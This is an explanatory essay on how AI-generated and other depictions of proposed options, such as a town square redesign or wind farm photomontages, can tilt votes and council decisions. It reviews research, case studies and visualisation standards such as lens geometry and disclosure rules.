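# How AI-generated depictions of proposed options can steer group decisions

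## What a picture adds to a choice between options

Groups often have to choose between things that do not exist yet, such as when a council decides whether a developer may build on a site, a jury picks a design for a library, or a town votes on what to do with a piece of land. The people deciding usually look at pictures of the proposed result, and AI image generators now produce realistic ones of almost any proposal within minutes. These pictures help people who cannot read a plan, but they can also change a decision for reasons that have little to do with the proposals.

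A council meeting in Leawood, Kansas, on 17 August 2026 came close to the second outcome. The council was considering a revised plan for One35, a development of 190 apartments in several buildings along one of the city's main streets. Hammill (2026), in *‘Botched’ renderings and ChaptGPT mix-up nearly derail Leawood council’s vote*, reports that the renderings (realistic pictures of the unbuilt project) convinced some members that it had doubled in size since the earlier version, although its total floor area was roughly the same. Curt Petersen, the lawyer presenting the plan, said the mistake arose partly because the renderings showed the building from slightly different angles. An architect, Patrick Reuter, then explained the drawings, which calmed some of the members. The plan passed by 5 votes to 2, though one member who voted for it called the presentation "botched".

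The explanation deserves some caution because Petersen was there to get the plan approved. Members also had other reasons to find the project large. The design had changed, and two buildings now looked like a single front 640 feet long. Several members had also come straight from another meeting about how many apartments Leawood should allow. Nobody can say how much of the alarm the angles caused.

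Hammill does not describe the renderings as AI-made. The AI error at the meeting was about the height of the Eiffel Tower, which ChatGPT had given as 400 feet instead of 1,083. A member who thought the building was too long had compared it with the tower. The case is useful because the suspected cause, the choice of camera position, is so ordinary. Someone has to make that choice for every picture of a building, whatever tool makes the picture, and no building plan specifies the right position.

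### What a proposal leaves open

In an invented example, a town is about to vote on its main square, which measures 60 metres by 40 and now holds eighty parked cars. The town council wrote the ballot, which offers three options. The square could stay a car park, become a fully paved market with thirty stalls that trade on Thursdays and Saturdays, or become a garden with lawns, benches and twenty trees. Before the vote, the council will send every household a leaflet with a picture of each option.

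The car park, the market and the garden are the *options*, the proposals the group is choosing between. The car park is also the *status quo*, the option of leaving things as they are. A *depiction* is a picture, video, mockup or simulated walk-through that shows what an option would look like if chosen. The council is the *convenor*, the body that runs the decision and commissions the material voters see.

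A picture of the garden has to settle thousands of facts, while the proposal settles perhaps half a dozen. "Twenty trees" is enough for a ballot paper, but whoever draws them must decide on their species, age and health, the season and the weather, who is in the garden, whether the benches are full and whether there is litter. All of this is *unspecified detail*, meaning anything a depiction must show that the proposal does not settle. The picture's maker can hardly leave it out, since a picture with no people in it shows a deserted garden. So the person or program that makes the picture decides what the proposal left open, and voters can't easily tell those decisions from the council's.

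A *faithful depiction* is one that contradicts nothing in the proposal. A picture of a market with forty stalls would fail. Full-grown limes would also fail if the council had promised saplings, but it promised only trees, so a faithful picture can show either full-grown limes or twenty thin saplings tied to stakes. Every option has many faithful depictions, and they can look like pictures of different places.

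A faithful picture can therefore still steer the choice. The market would trade two days a week, so a picture of a crowded Saturday morning is faithful, and so is one of the bare paving people would cross on the other five days. Comparing either option with the existing car park raises another problem. The council can photograph the car park, and the photograph will include the oil stains and that afternoon's weather, while the leaflet may show the proposed garden beside it as it would look in June.

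If the leaflet then changes how people vote, whether that is good or bad depends on what caused the change. *Tilt* is the part of a change in support that comes from how someone drew the options rather than from how the options really differ. The rest may be sound. For example, a voter who reads "lawns, benches and twenty trees" and imagines nothing in particular may see a picture, understand what the place would be like, and reasonably decide they want it.

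Suppose a council asks voters to choose between a garden, a car park and a market, and 25 per cent choose the garden after reading the facts in words only. That figure is the garden's *text baseline*, the support an option receives when people get the same facts without pictures. The council then tests two leaflets on two large, random groups of voters. Both leaflets contain the same pictures of the car park and the market. One shows the garden in sunshine under mature trees, and 40 per cent choose it. The other shows the garden under cloud, with saplings, and 30 per cent choose it. Both pictures are faithful and show the same garden, so the ten-point difference comes from how it was drawn.

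The comparison does not show which leaflet is closer to what the town would actually get. It also does not explain why even the cloudy leaflet raised support by five points over the text baseline. Those five points could come from better understanding, tilt, or some of each, so a gap between pictures and words is not by itself a measure of tilt.

### How an AI makes a depiction

How much of a picture the program decides depends a good deal on the method used to make it. Four methods are common, and they differ in which parts of the picture come from measurements of the real site or design.

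The quickest way to picture an option is to type a description into an image model. The model works without measurements, so it fills in the size of the square, the buildings around it and the height of the stalls from what such places usually look like. The description may also change before it reaches the image model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, explains that when a developer requests a picture through one of the company's general-purpose language models, that model automatically rewrites the request. In the guide's example, the request is for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf, and the rewritten version adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is "warm, heartwarming". A request for a public garden goes through the same process, and a picture of the garden in a heartwarming style would promote the proposal as well as illustrate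 it. Developers can at least check for such additions, because the system returns the rewritten text with the picture.

OpenAI warns that its image models may have difficulty placing elements precisely in images where the layout matters, as it does in any picture of a site. A drawing can help. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) presented a feature called Sketch, which turns a user's rough drawing of an arrangement, such as the layout of a room, into a finished image. The arrangement then comes from the user, but the scale does so only if the user drew to scale and the model kept to it.

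A second route starts from a photograph of the real site. *Inpainting* means having an AI model redraw a chosen part of an existing photograph. The user marks the area to change, such as the tarmac of the car park, with a second image called a mask, and describes what should appear there. The church behind the square, the shopfronts and the camera position stay as they were in the photograph, while the model generates everything inside the mask, including its size. Thirty stalls will look about the right height beside the shopfronts, because the model has learned what looks right, but no step in the process checks their height in metres.

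The older technique is *photomontage*, a photograph of a real site with the proposed structure added to it. Its maker can leave everything outside the new structure exactly as the camera recorded it. Inpainting is less certain to do this. OpenAI says Images 2.5 is better than its predecessor at changing only what the user asked to change, but its developer guide describes the mask as guidance whose exact shape the model may not follow. The "complexity" setting controls how much the model plans before it draws. OpenAI suggests that low complexity can suit focused edits and warns that high complexity, the default, can introduce unwanted changes. A convenor who inpaints a garden with the default settings may find that the model has also made the shops next door look tidier.

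Third, a designer can build a 3D model of the proposal and have software render it from a chosen viewpoint. This method relies the most on measurement, since heights, widths and distances come from the design and the software can calculate where shadows fall at a given hour and date. But the designer still picks the viewpoint, date and hour, and two correct renderings from different viewpoints can mislead when shown together, as Petersen thought had happened in Leawood. Plain renderings also look lifeless, so the designer may ask an image model to add foliage, paving and passers-by. The model may also change the design, for example by widening a path, and only a comparison with the original rendering will show whether it has.

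The last route is video. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026), describes the video model that Google released in early November 2026. The model makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds and accepts photographs and short clips as references. Video costs seven cents a second at ordinary resolution, or about a dollar for the longest clip. Users can edit the result in conversation, changing the background or the light without generating the whole clip again, so a campaigner can change the weather over the garden with a one-sentence request. A reference photograph may keep the appearance of the place fairly consistent, but movement adds details that nobody specified and that a still picture would not need to show, such as how many passers-by stop and whether they seem to be enjoying themselves.

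World models are AI systems that go further, generating a scene the viewer can move around in. In *Genie 4 is now available*, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced on 18 November that Google was opening its newest world model to AI Ultra subscribers. A scene can begin from a text description or a single image, and the user can then change the weather or add characters while walking through it. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists "spatial design" among the system's possible uses.

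Two voters who walk through such a scene could see different gardens, because the model generates the scene as they move. Researchers who work on the system explained the process in *Like 2021 with LLMs*, a heise online interview about the previous version, Genie 3. The user presses a button to go left, right or forward, and the model calculates the next frame in response. Genie 3 could start from a real location in Google's Street View, at that time only in the United States, and generate the world onward from there. The scene is therefore most closely tied to the real place at the starting point. A voter who goes past the edge of the starting image and looks behind the trees sees a place that no photograph recorded and no designer drew, and a neighbour who turns the other way sees different inventions.

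Genie 4 currently has considerable limits. Google DeepMind states that it cannot simulate real locations with perfect accuracy, that visual details can drift during a session, and that a session lasts around a minute. For a vote about one particular square, a convenor mostly needs an accurate picture of the place, so a good photomontage is still better. But a photomontage is much less exciting, and a council preparing a leaflet may put excitement ahead of accuracy.

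Still images are quick and cheap to make. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, and that the faster of its two new models can make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. The price calculator in the developer guide estimates about two and a half cents an image. At that rate, two hundred pictures of the garden cost about five dollars, plus smaller charges for prompts and reference photographs. A supporter of the garden could therefore tilt a vote without using a false picture, by generating two hundred faithful depictions, printing the most attractive one and deleting the rest. Checking the printed picture against the proposal would not reveal this selection.

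### Who draws, and what to do about it

The same problem arises in decisions that have nothing to do with town squares. Design teams choose between mockups of unbuilt products, company boards approve buildings on the strength of a few slides, competition juries compare entries on paper, and voters in referendums see whatever the official booklet and the rival campaigns show them. An important difference between these settings is who makes the pictures. In a competition, each entrant draws its own option, so every picture has an advocate behind it. Before a council, the developer's proposal often has pictures while the status quo has none. In the invented town, a single convenor commissions all three pictures, which at least makes it possible to ask for even treatment.

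People disagree about how a convenor should illustrate the options, and their views fall roughly into four groups. Some would use realistic pictures, because most voters cannot picture a place from a plan or a paragraph. The landscape gardener Humphry Repton did this with before-and-after drawings two centuries ago, and researchers have more recently tried it with AI pictures of car-free streets. Others would standardise the pictures, giving every option the same viewpoint, light and level of detail. A third group would make the pictures rougher, using sketchy lines for the parts that are still undecided. A fourth would keep the realism but show several rival pictures of each option, such as a garden with saplings in the rain and the same garden in June.

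## The case for showing people realistic pictures

Every voter in the invented town has used the car park, but all they know of the proposed garden is the leaflet's line about lawns, benches and twenty trees. Planners, campaigners and researchers who want more depictions argue that, because of this difference, many people will vote to keep the familiar place if the ballot describes the options only in words.

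Behavioural scientist Rachit Dubey summarised the argument to Walsh in *Sustainable policies get a boost from AI-generated visuals*: "Maybe people just don't know how good it could be." In *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*, Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024) used AI to redraw busy American streets without cars and found that the pictures raised support for an invented transport bill.

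### The advantage of what already exists

The best evidence that proposals suffer when people only read about them comes from Ireland. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy*, Andersson, McGowan and colleagues (2023) asked 800 people to rate a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Everyone read a description without pictures, but about half read that the town already had this layout and the others that it was a proposal. On a scale from 1 to 7, the existing layout averaged 5.47 and the planned one 4.68. The researchers counted scores below 4 as opposition. Fewer than 10 per cent of those rating the existing layout opposed it, compared with almost 25 per cent of those rating the plan. The gap was about twice as large as the one between drivers and non-drivers.

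Moleman, van Wee and colleagues (2025), in *The role of status quo bias in shaping support*, reported three Dutch experiments on road pricing, urban speed limits and train fares. Each policy got more support when the survey presented it as the current arrangement than when it presented it as the alternative.

Plans start at a disadvantage, but these results don't show that this is because people fail to picture them. The Irish town was imaginary, so people who read about the existing layout had never seen it either, and they still liked it better. The two descriptions also differed slightly. Only the proposal mentioned that car parking outside the shops would be removed, and some of the gap may be a reaction to that. Some caution about plans is also reasonable. Andersson and colleagues point out that building works and uncertainty are real drawbacks of change, and with an existing layout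 these are already over.

Supporters of depictions can also point to how opinion changes once a scheme opens. In Gothenburg, support for a congestion charge rose from 33 to 50 per cent after the city introduced it, according to research that Moleman and colleagues review. If people warmed to the charge because they saw what it did, a good picture might give voters some of that experience in advance. But the researchers who studied Gothenburg thought the rise came mainly from a preference for whatever is already in place, and that larger benefits or smaller drawbacks than people had expected could not adequately explain it. A picture can make a planned garden familiar, but it does not put the garden in place, so it may not raise support in the same way.

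A stronger part of the case is that words carry slant too. Dubey and colleagues deliberately wrote their transport bill to be "ambitious and antagonistic" so they could test pictures on a divisive proposal. A council can do the same thing by accident. "The garden would replace eighty parking spaces" and "the garden would replace the tarmac" are both true of the invented square, but they would probably win different numbers of votes. The text baseline therefore depends on who wrote the text, and a convenor who bans pictures still lets that writer influence the vote.

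### Who can read a plan, and who can pay for a picture

Architects and planners normally describe a proposal with plans, which show it from above, and sections, which show it as if sliced through. People without design training often struggle to picture the finished place from these drawings. The US Forest Service's *Leveraging generative AI for landscape planning* says that for most people, "words are not enough". Some researchers think still pictures are not enough either. In an experiment on a street redesign, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) showed some participants a narrated 360-degree video with sound.

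Training helps people make pictures as well as read them. One designer in *StreetDesignAI* (2026), a study of an AI tool for planning cycle routes, said that "not everyone can draw" and that even those who can draw cannot produce realistic renderings as fast as the tool. Developers have long been able to hire someone to draw their proposals, while residents who opposed them often had to respond by letter. Cheap AI images let those residents show what they would prefer.

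The Forest Service's own project shows how much time the tools can save. Forest Service and university researchers showed farmers, landowners and others in the American Midwest AI pictures of five ways to diversify local farming, and asked them to write on sticky notes what they would keep and change. After the first two workshops, in Illinois and Iowa, a thorough analysis of the notes and transcripts took more than a month. In Indiana, the team grouped the notes in ten minutes and within an hour had new pictures that reflected participants' comments.

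Developers get these savings too. In an article for The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, staff of the property firm JLL described remaking Wellington's streets in pictures with a phone, Adobe's AI tools and "a spare afternoon". A residents' group could now do the same and would benefit from it, but it would still lack the measured 3D model behind a professional rendering and the standing to present its picture to the council. In Leawood, the developer's side had a lawyer and an architect in the room to explain the drawings.

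### Montréal and Nelson

*WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025), a study in Montréal, gives the fullest account of residents making such pictures themselves. The researchers contacted more than a hundred community and civic organisations and recruited 14 residents, including wheelchair users, older people and members of racial and religious minorities. Five AI specialists, five architects or planners and five note-takers joined them. They worked in five groups on imagined places such as a suburban park, a downtown plaza and a pedestrian street in a historic district. Each group talked for about half an hour, then spent three hours typing descriptions into a website built on the image model Stable Diffusion XL, which returned four pictures for each description. The groups wrote about 440 descriptions in total.

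Residents supplied most of the design ideas, and participants found the session less dry than an ordinary consultation. One said it felt as if "we're all brainstorming together". When the model added a wooden bench that nobody had requested, people liked it and asked for wooden benches in later descriptions. Guridi, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *From Fake Perfects to Conversational Imperfects*, see such imperfections as a strength of AI images in public design because they give people something to talk about. However, Kubota, Maruya and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*, found that some concerns dropped out of discussion as groups revised their images.

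The group welcomed the bench because they were still deciding what they wanted, but in a leaflet sent out before a vote, it would be one more detail that the proposal didn't specify.

Other details that the model invented were less welcome. Participants who asked for benches suited to wheelchair users got pictures with wheelchairs scattered about, and the model seldom adjusted the slope of a ramp or the space around a bench. Requests for particular Montréal neighbourhoods sometimes produced streets that looked only vaguely like Montréal, or like somewhere in Europe. French speakers typed in English because the model handled it better, which put some residents at a disadvantage even though the tool was meant to widen participation. The model, Stable Diffusion XL, dates from 2023. Newer models follow instructions more closely, but they may still produce convincing pictures of ramps that are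 too steep to use.

Mushkani and colleagues also interviewed six planning and design professionals, one of whom warned that "an infinity of images can create expectations too high". The final decision depends on budgets, zoning and political will, which the researchers note rarely appear in a generated picture. They recommend labelling each image "conceptual, not final", adding hints about feasibility, and showing the concept next to a view of the existing site.

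The Montréal workshop is decent evidence that pictures help people join in, but it offers little evidence about whether they help people choose well. It had no comparison group that worked without pictures, the residents who took part had volunteered, and nobody had to choose a final design.

Tavakolinia, Bowring and Toueir (2026), in *Enhancing participatory urban design with AI-generated visualisations*, made AI pictures for workshops on reviving the centre of Nelson, a small city in New Zealand. The pictures showed three scenarios that drew on revitalisation strategies from other countries. The researchers compared introducing AI images before the engagement with introducing them during it, and reported a trade-off between efficiency and inclusivity. Presumably pictures made in advance save time but leave participants reacting to somebody else's ideas. They concluded that the images improved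 understanding and gave people a greater sense of ownership, but that images could mislead if they were too polished or wrong about the local setting.

In Tavakolinia's doctoral thesis on the same city, *Cultivating urban vitality in small historic city centres* (2025), however, workshops and interviews using AI images brought out conflicting visions of the centre. These visions varied with people's age, culture, profession and travel experience. Tavakolinia concluded that the city would have to negotiate between them, since seeking consensus would not be enough.

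### Possible's car-free districts

The British climate charity Possible used pictures to win people over to a cause. In autumn 2022 it brought nine Londoners together to reimagine Hyde Park Corner, a roundabout with four to six lanes of traffic. Possible's *Car Free Visions* describes the result as a Saturday afternoon in July 2030, with a cooling breeze under the trees, butterflies, fruit to pick and music from a free concert. The charity does not say that AI made the accompanying image.

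That November it polled 1,073 adults in London. Before seeing the image, 49 per cent supported pedestrianising the junction, 27 per cent opposed it and 24 per cent did not know. Afterwards, 72 per cent supported it. Possible's press release for the campaign, *Car free visions of areas in London, Paris, and New York*, reports smaller rises for similar schemes in Paris (from 58 to 69 per cent) and New York (from 60 to 74 per cent). Khan Adeogun (2023), head of the charity's car-free campaign, concluded in *Building better streets on the foundations of strong evidence* that "we have to show people where we're trying to take them."

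This was advocacy, since the campaign was pressing the mayors of all three cities to cut traffic. Possible's *Car Free Visions of 4 major cities unveiled to the public* (2023) describes how the charity then put pictures of streets in Bristol, London, Birmingham and Leeds on billboards near those streets. It is proper for a campaign to do this, but a council that used the same method in an official leaflet would also be campaigning.

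The polls are also weak evidence of the pictures' effect. The same people answered twice, and Possible mentions no comparison group that answered twice without seeing an image. The second question was also different. According to Khan Adeogun, it asked whether people would support the scheme if it looked like the picture. Someone could reasonably say yes while doubting that the junction would ever look that way.

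### Showing a benefit is not showing an option

Possible's plan for Hyde Park Corner would stop traffic on two arms of the junction and reduce other vehicles to one lane in each direction. The written scene follows a person strolling away from a picnic and leaves out the driver waiting in the remaining lane. It shows a benefit of the plan but not its other effects. Dubey and colleagues likewise describe their images as showing the "positive impacts" of transport policies. One designer in *StreetDesignAI* liked AI pictures because "it helps sell the vision to stakeholders", which is different from helping stakeholders judge it.

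The supporters' case is weakest on costs, because their argument about imagination applies there too. If voters cannot imagine a garden they have never seen, they will also have trouble imagining the surrounding streets on a Saturday once eighty parking spaces have gone, the months of building work, or the lawn in February. If words are not enough to convey the garden, they are not enough to convey these costs either. A picture of the square cannot show some other costs at all, such as the yearly maintenance bill.

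Supporters can reply that people already look for a proposal's drawbacks unprompted. After rating the Irish town, participants chose topics they wanted to read about. Among those judging the plan, 70 per cent chose the effects on local businesses and 47 per cent chose how long construction would take. Among those who thought the layout already existed, the figures were 55 and 37 per cent, and more people asked about health. Andersson and colleagues suggest that a proposal prompts people to ask first what could go wrong. Drivers also know from experience what it is like to hunt for a parking space but have no such experience of the garden, so supporters can argue that a picture of the benefits shows voters what they are missing.

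That is a good reason to depict the garden, but not to leave out the drawbacks. People can worry about local shops without knowing how the plan would affect those shops. When the Irish participants could read more about the topics they had picked, 40 per cent of those judging the plan raised their rating, compared with 23 per cent of those judging the existing layout. If voters' fears are exaggerated, an honest depiction of the drawbacks should help the proposal.

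Another problem with using an attractive picture to offset the advantage of the status quo is that nobody knows how attractive it should be. This justification also doesn't apply when voters compare two proposals. The market and the garden are both plans, so the car park's advantage over them is no reason to show one in better weather than the other.

Some supporters would accept all this but answer that cheap images also make it easy to show a proposal's drawbacks. *The urban right to AI* (2026) suggests that opposing sides in a contested project could generate variations of a scenario to "clarify trade-offs", for example between comfort and affordability. In the invented town, pictures of the garden in February and of cars circling the next street would cost only a few more cents, but a council that favours the garden has little incentive to print them.

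## The case for common rules on how pictures are made

People who want common rules accept realistic pictures, but they don't trust a proposal's supporters or opponents to choose the weather, the viewpoint and the age of the trees. They want rules for those choices in place before a dispute begins, which might, for example, require a council that favours a proposed garden to show how it would look in February. They also want whoever makes the pictures to keep records that let an outsider check the result.

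Wind farms are a good test of this approach. Scotland's nature agency first published guidance on pictures of proposed turbines in 2006, so the industry, its opponents and their lawyers have had plenty of time to find weak points in the guidance.

### From Repton's drawings to a code of ethics

Humphry Repton presented his before-and-after drawings in volumes called the Red Books. *What you see is not always what you get* (Downes and Lange, 2015) recounts that Repton worried about scale, because trees vary too much in height for viewers to judge distance by them. He preferred to use a horse, a sheep or a cow. The town square has the same problem, since a viewer who mistakes a sapling for a full-grown tree will think the garden is larger than it is.

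Repton was also selling the designs in the drawings. In 1977 the urban designer Donald Appleyard wrote of growing pressure on designers to persuade the public that their projects were worthwhile. Downes and Lange also cite Appleyard on *response equivalence*, the degree to which people react to a depiction as they would to the real place. This is probably the best standard for a picture, but nobody can apply it to an unbuilt garden because there is no real garden to compare the picture with. Rules about method can serve as a substitute, because people can check before the vote whether a picture follows them.

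The best-known proposal for such rules is *Guidance for crystal ball gazers* by Stephen Sheppard, a specialist in landscape planning (Sheppard, 2001). Sheppard argued that computer pictures of future landscapes had become popular in planning without any agreed procedures or training for the people who made them, and expected more lawsuits over differences between the pictures and what developers built. The proposed code of ethics has six principles. The table's examples of what each principle guards against come from the invented town.

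| Principle | What the maker should do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Match the expected appearance of the place as closely as possible | Forty stalls in a market that would have thirty |
| Representativeness | Show typical or important views, conditions and times | A garden that voters see only in June sunshine |
| Visual clarity | Make the contents easy to see | A print so small or hazy that it hides the parked cars in the next street |
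| Interest | Hold people's attention without dazzling them | A drawing that nobody looks at, or a spectacle that distracts from the choice |
| Legitimacy | Explain the method, the assumptions and the uncertainty | A convincing picture that nobody can question |
| Access | Give the public the pictures in several formats | Pictures that only officials and the developer have seen |

A rule requiring accuracy is the easiest of these to enforce, since anyone can count stalls, but it would not stop a campaigner from printing the prettiest of many accurate pictures. A rule requiring pictures to be representative is meant to prevent that. However, somebody has to decide what a typical day in the garden looks like, and the garden's supporters and opponents will disagree.

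The right principles also depend on what the picture is for. In separate work on picturing climate change, Sheppard set out principles of disclosure, drama and defensibility. Drama may be reasonable when the aim is to make people take a danger seriously, but in an official leaflet about three options it would bias the choice.

In *Peering through the smoke?*, MacFarlane, Stagg and colleagues (2005), who made such pictures themselves, supported the idea of a code but acknowledged that it would leave much to the maker. Makers would still have to choose the viewpoint, season, weather and colours, and where to put people, animals, vehicles and individual trees. The researchers asked makers to be open about these decisions and the values behind them, because different groups can read the same scene very differently.

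### How to make a photomontage that others can check

Two British bodies have turned these ideas into detailed instructions. Scottish Natural Heritage, now called NatureScot, set out its standards in *Visual Representation of Wind Farms* (2017). On its *Visual representation of wind farms* page, NatureScot tells developers to meet these standards whenever a wind farm needs an environmental impact assessment. For other kinds of development, many planners use the Landscape Institute's *Visual Representation of Development Proposals* (2019). The institute, the professional body for landscape architects in the UK, has been reviewing that guidance since January 2024.

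The Landscape Institute separates technical pictures, which serve as evidence in a planning decision, from illustrative ones, such as an artist's impression in a brochure. Its rules cover only technical pictures and become stricter as the stakes rise. An annotated photograph may be enough for a single house, but for a large wind farm at a public inquiry, the institute recommends a photomontage with enough data for someone else to verify it.

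The developer first agrees a list of viewpoints for the pictures with the planning authority, usually between 10 and 25 for a Scottish wind farm. Scottish Natural Heritage tells photographers not to stand where a single tree hides the turbines, and not to step into a field to avoid roadside trees if the picture is meant to show the view from the road. The photographer records the grid reference and photographs the tripod so that somebody else can find the same spot. Ordinary satellite positioning is nearly always accurate enough for distant turbines. If a new building would stand just across the street, an error of a few metres can change what it hides, so a surveyor may need to fix the camera's position to within a metre.

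The camera has a full-frame sensor (36 by 24 millimetres) and a lens with a fixed focal length of 50 millimetres. Each photograph covers 39.6 degrees from side to side and 27 degrees from top to bottom. A longer focal length would show less of the scene and make everything in it larger. The camera stands level, 1.5 metres above the ground.

Next, software uses map data to draw a *wireline*, an outline of the hills and the proposed turbines as they would appear from the camera's position. The maker lays the wireline over the photograph and adjusts it until the drawn hills match the real ones across the whole width. If near and distant hills won't line up at the same time, the recorded camera position is wrong. Once they match, the software can render each turbine at its planned position and height, lit from the same direction as in the photograph. Over long distances, the maker also has to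 allow for the curve of the Earth, which lowers a turbine 20 kilometres away by about 27 metres.

The finished photomontage covers 53.5 by 18.2 degrees and is 820 millimetres wide and 260 high in print. The sheet has an instruction to view it flat "at a comfortable arm's length". The sheet also includes details of the photograph. For example, SSE Renewables' *Viewpoint 10*, for the proposed Glentarken wind farm, lists the grid reference, camera model, lens, camera height, and the time and date of the photograph (18:26 on 2 May 2024).

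An objector who suspects a trick can then ask for the original photograph and its data, check the lens, and lay the wireline over the finished image. They can also measure a turbine on the print and work out whether it is the right height. Nobody could make these checks on a picture made by typing a description into an image model, because it has no original photograph, camera position or focal length.

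Even these rules leave some room for judgement. White turbines against a pale sky are hard to see in print, so makers commonly exaggerate the contrast. Scottish Natural Heritage accepts this if a suitably experienced professional does it with care and the developer describes it in the application. The rules also call for photographs taken in good visibility, which helps people see the turbines but doesn't represent an average day in Scotland.

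### Why a wide-angle view makes a turbine look smaller

The rules are strict about lenses because a developer can make a turbine look smaller without editing the photograph. Suppose a turbine 150 metres tall stands 5 kilometres from the camera. Its height is 3% of its distance from the camera (150 ÷ 5,000 = 0.03). A print shows the turbine at its true apparent size if the turbine's height on the paper is also 3% of the distance from the paper to the viewer's eye.

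The distance at which this works is called the *principal distance*. It equals the focal length multiplied by the enlargement from sensor to paper. Printing an image from a 36-millimetre-wide sensor at a width of 390 millimetres, which fits on an A3 sheet, enlarges it 10.83 times. With a 50-millimetre lens, the principal distance is 50 × 10.83, or about 542 millimetres, roughly arm's length. The turbine is 0.03 × 542, or about 16 millimetres, tall on the page.

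Suppose the photographer stands in the same place but uses a 24-millimetre wide-angle lens. The photograph now takes in about 74 degrees of landscape instead of 40, on the same size of sheet. The principal distance falls to 24 × 10.83, or 260 millimetres, and the turbine is less than 8 millimetres tall. It would look the right size to someone holding the page 26 centimetres from their eyes. Both prints are faithful depictions, but at arm's length the turbine in this one looks more than 10 kilometres away.

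Duncan Williams, a planning solicitor, describes accusations in the press that developers had used wide-angle lenses to make turbines look up to four times smaller. On a sheet of fixed width, that would take a view of well over 100 degrees, so the figure describes an extreme case. Williams doubts that such a picture is misleading if the developer clearly states which lens the photographer used. This seems too generous, because few residents who read "24 mm" under a picture will know to hold it closer to see the turbines at the right size.

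The Scottish rules make turbines look larger than correct geometry would, because people look at a flat print with two eyes and tend to find geometrically correct turbines too small. Their larger print has a principal distance of 812.5 millimetres, as if the photographer had used a 75-millimetre lens. The turbine in the example would be about 24 millimetres tall, which is one and a half times the geometrically correct size at arm's length. A University of Stirling study recommended the 75-millimetre standard for most wind-farm pictures, and Scottish Natural Heritage adopted it.

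The Landscape Institute accepts that enlargement for wind farms in open country. But when its working group tried the comparison in several cities, an enlargement about halfway between the geometric size and the Scottish one matched better. Scottish Natural Heritage still prefers that everyone use the same figure. For the three pictures in the town's leaflet, using the same enlargement probably matters more than using exactly the right one, because the same error would then affect every option. A shared enlargement would not fully solve the problem, though, because voters already know how big the car park is.

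### Opponents distort pictures too

Most of these rules are written as if only the developer had a reason to mislead, but a project's opponents can have one too. According to Williams, a community group opposed to a wind farm in Berkeley Vale, Gloucestershire, handed out leaflets with photomontages of the turbines. The planning authority then refused permission because of the visual impact. The developer complained to the Advertising Standards Authority, the UK's advertising regulator, that the images showed the turbines in the wrong place and with blades of the wrong length. The regulator ruled that the images broke its rules on misleading advertising.

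Williams writes that the ruling gave the developer grounds to challenge the refusal. The account does not establish that the leaflets caused the refusal, and the planning authority may have seen better pictures. But it shows why a convenor should apply the same rules to everyone who submits a picture, especially now that residents' groups can make realistic ones with AI.

The ruling came after the decision, and this delay is the main weakness of relying on complaints. Errors in a developer's pictures can take even longer to emerge. Williams points out that people may discover them only once the turbines are running, and by then a wind farm that follows its approved plans and conditions is lawful. A court can hear a late challenge only in rare circumstances. If the invented town were in Britain, the regulator might also have no power to act on a false picture of the garden in a campaign leaflet,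 because the advertising code exempts material whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum.

### When wind-farm rules meet a solar farm

A rule that works for one kind of project may be wrong for another. When a developer appealed for permission to build a solar farm near Marden, in Kent, its designers made photomontages in the 53.5-degree format from the Scottish wind-farm guidance. The *Review of Photography and Visual Material*, a critique of those pictures, argues that this was a fundamental mistake. Wind turbines can be more than 150 metres tall, while the solar panels would be about 3 metres tall and spread over a wide area. From one viewpoint the panels would fill at least 120 degrees of the view. Even the wider context picture covered only 90 degrees, so it left out some of the panels.

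A wide view of a solar farm shows how far the panels extend, while a narrow one gives a better impression of their size, and one sheet of paper can't do both well. The Landscape Institute had already allowed for this in its guidance, which recommends wide panoramas, on several large sheets if necessary, but warns that they look unrealistic at close range unless people curve the paper around themselves.

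Some of the reviewer's other complaints were not about the format. Pictures of the site ten years after construction showed trees at least 10 metres tall, which the reviewer thought very unlikely. The trees were meant to hide the panels, so drawing them too tall made the solar farm less visible. In another picture the fence looked 20 to 30 metres away, although the plan put it within 10 metres. The review presents one side of a planning dispute, and the designers may have had answers. But the reviewer also praised their camera, lens and accurate record of where they had stood. They had followed the rules that are easiest to check and still, according to the reviewer, drawn the trees too tall.

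A rule can also cause trouble when it is used for a purpose it wasn't designed for. The Landscape Institute asks for pictures that show a development's maximum effect, such as a winter view when bare branches no longer screen a building. That makes sense for judging how much harm the development might do to a landscape. But if the town council applied the same rule to its leaflet, the garden would appear without leaves or flowers, while the car park would look much the same as in summer. The rule would favour the car park even though all three pictures followed it.

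### What an AI label tells the viewer

Most new rules on AI images deal with disclosure. In 2024 the Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England, issued guidance on the use of AI in evidence. Under the guidance, anyone who submits material that AI has created or altered should label it, name the tool and take responsibility for its accuracy. For images, they should also identify what AI has changed, such as a building it has added or removed. This last step is the most useful for depictions because it shows viewers which parts the camera did not record.

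The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach. Companies that provide image generators must add machine-readable marks to their output, and people who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The EU's 2024 timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties, but the EU has since moved to give companies whose generators were already on the market more time to add the marks. Neither duty fits the town's leaflet well. A machine-readable mark in an image file doesn't help someone reading a printed page. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers images of existing places only if they would falsely appear authentic, and a voter who knows that the garden is a proposal won't mistake its picture for a photograph of a real garden.

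Atlanta's council went further in June 2026 and asked the city to prefer "human-created visual media" in its official communications. Abusaid (2026), in *‘AI slop’ resolution seeks to reel in city’s use of artificial intelligence*, reports that council member Kelsea Bond proposed the resolution after noticing strange images on the city's social media pages. The city confirmed that AI had made one of them, a picture of teenagers at a skating rink, and said that other suspicious images came from a stock-photo library. Bond was worried about misinformation, bias and whether people could tell real content from synthetic. None of the images depicted an option in a vote. A human illustrator could follow the resolution and still make an option look more appealing, for example by always showing the garden in sunshine.

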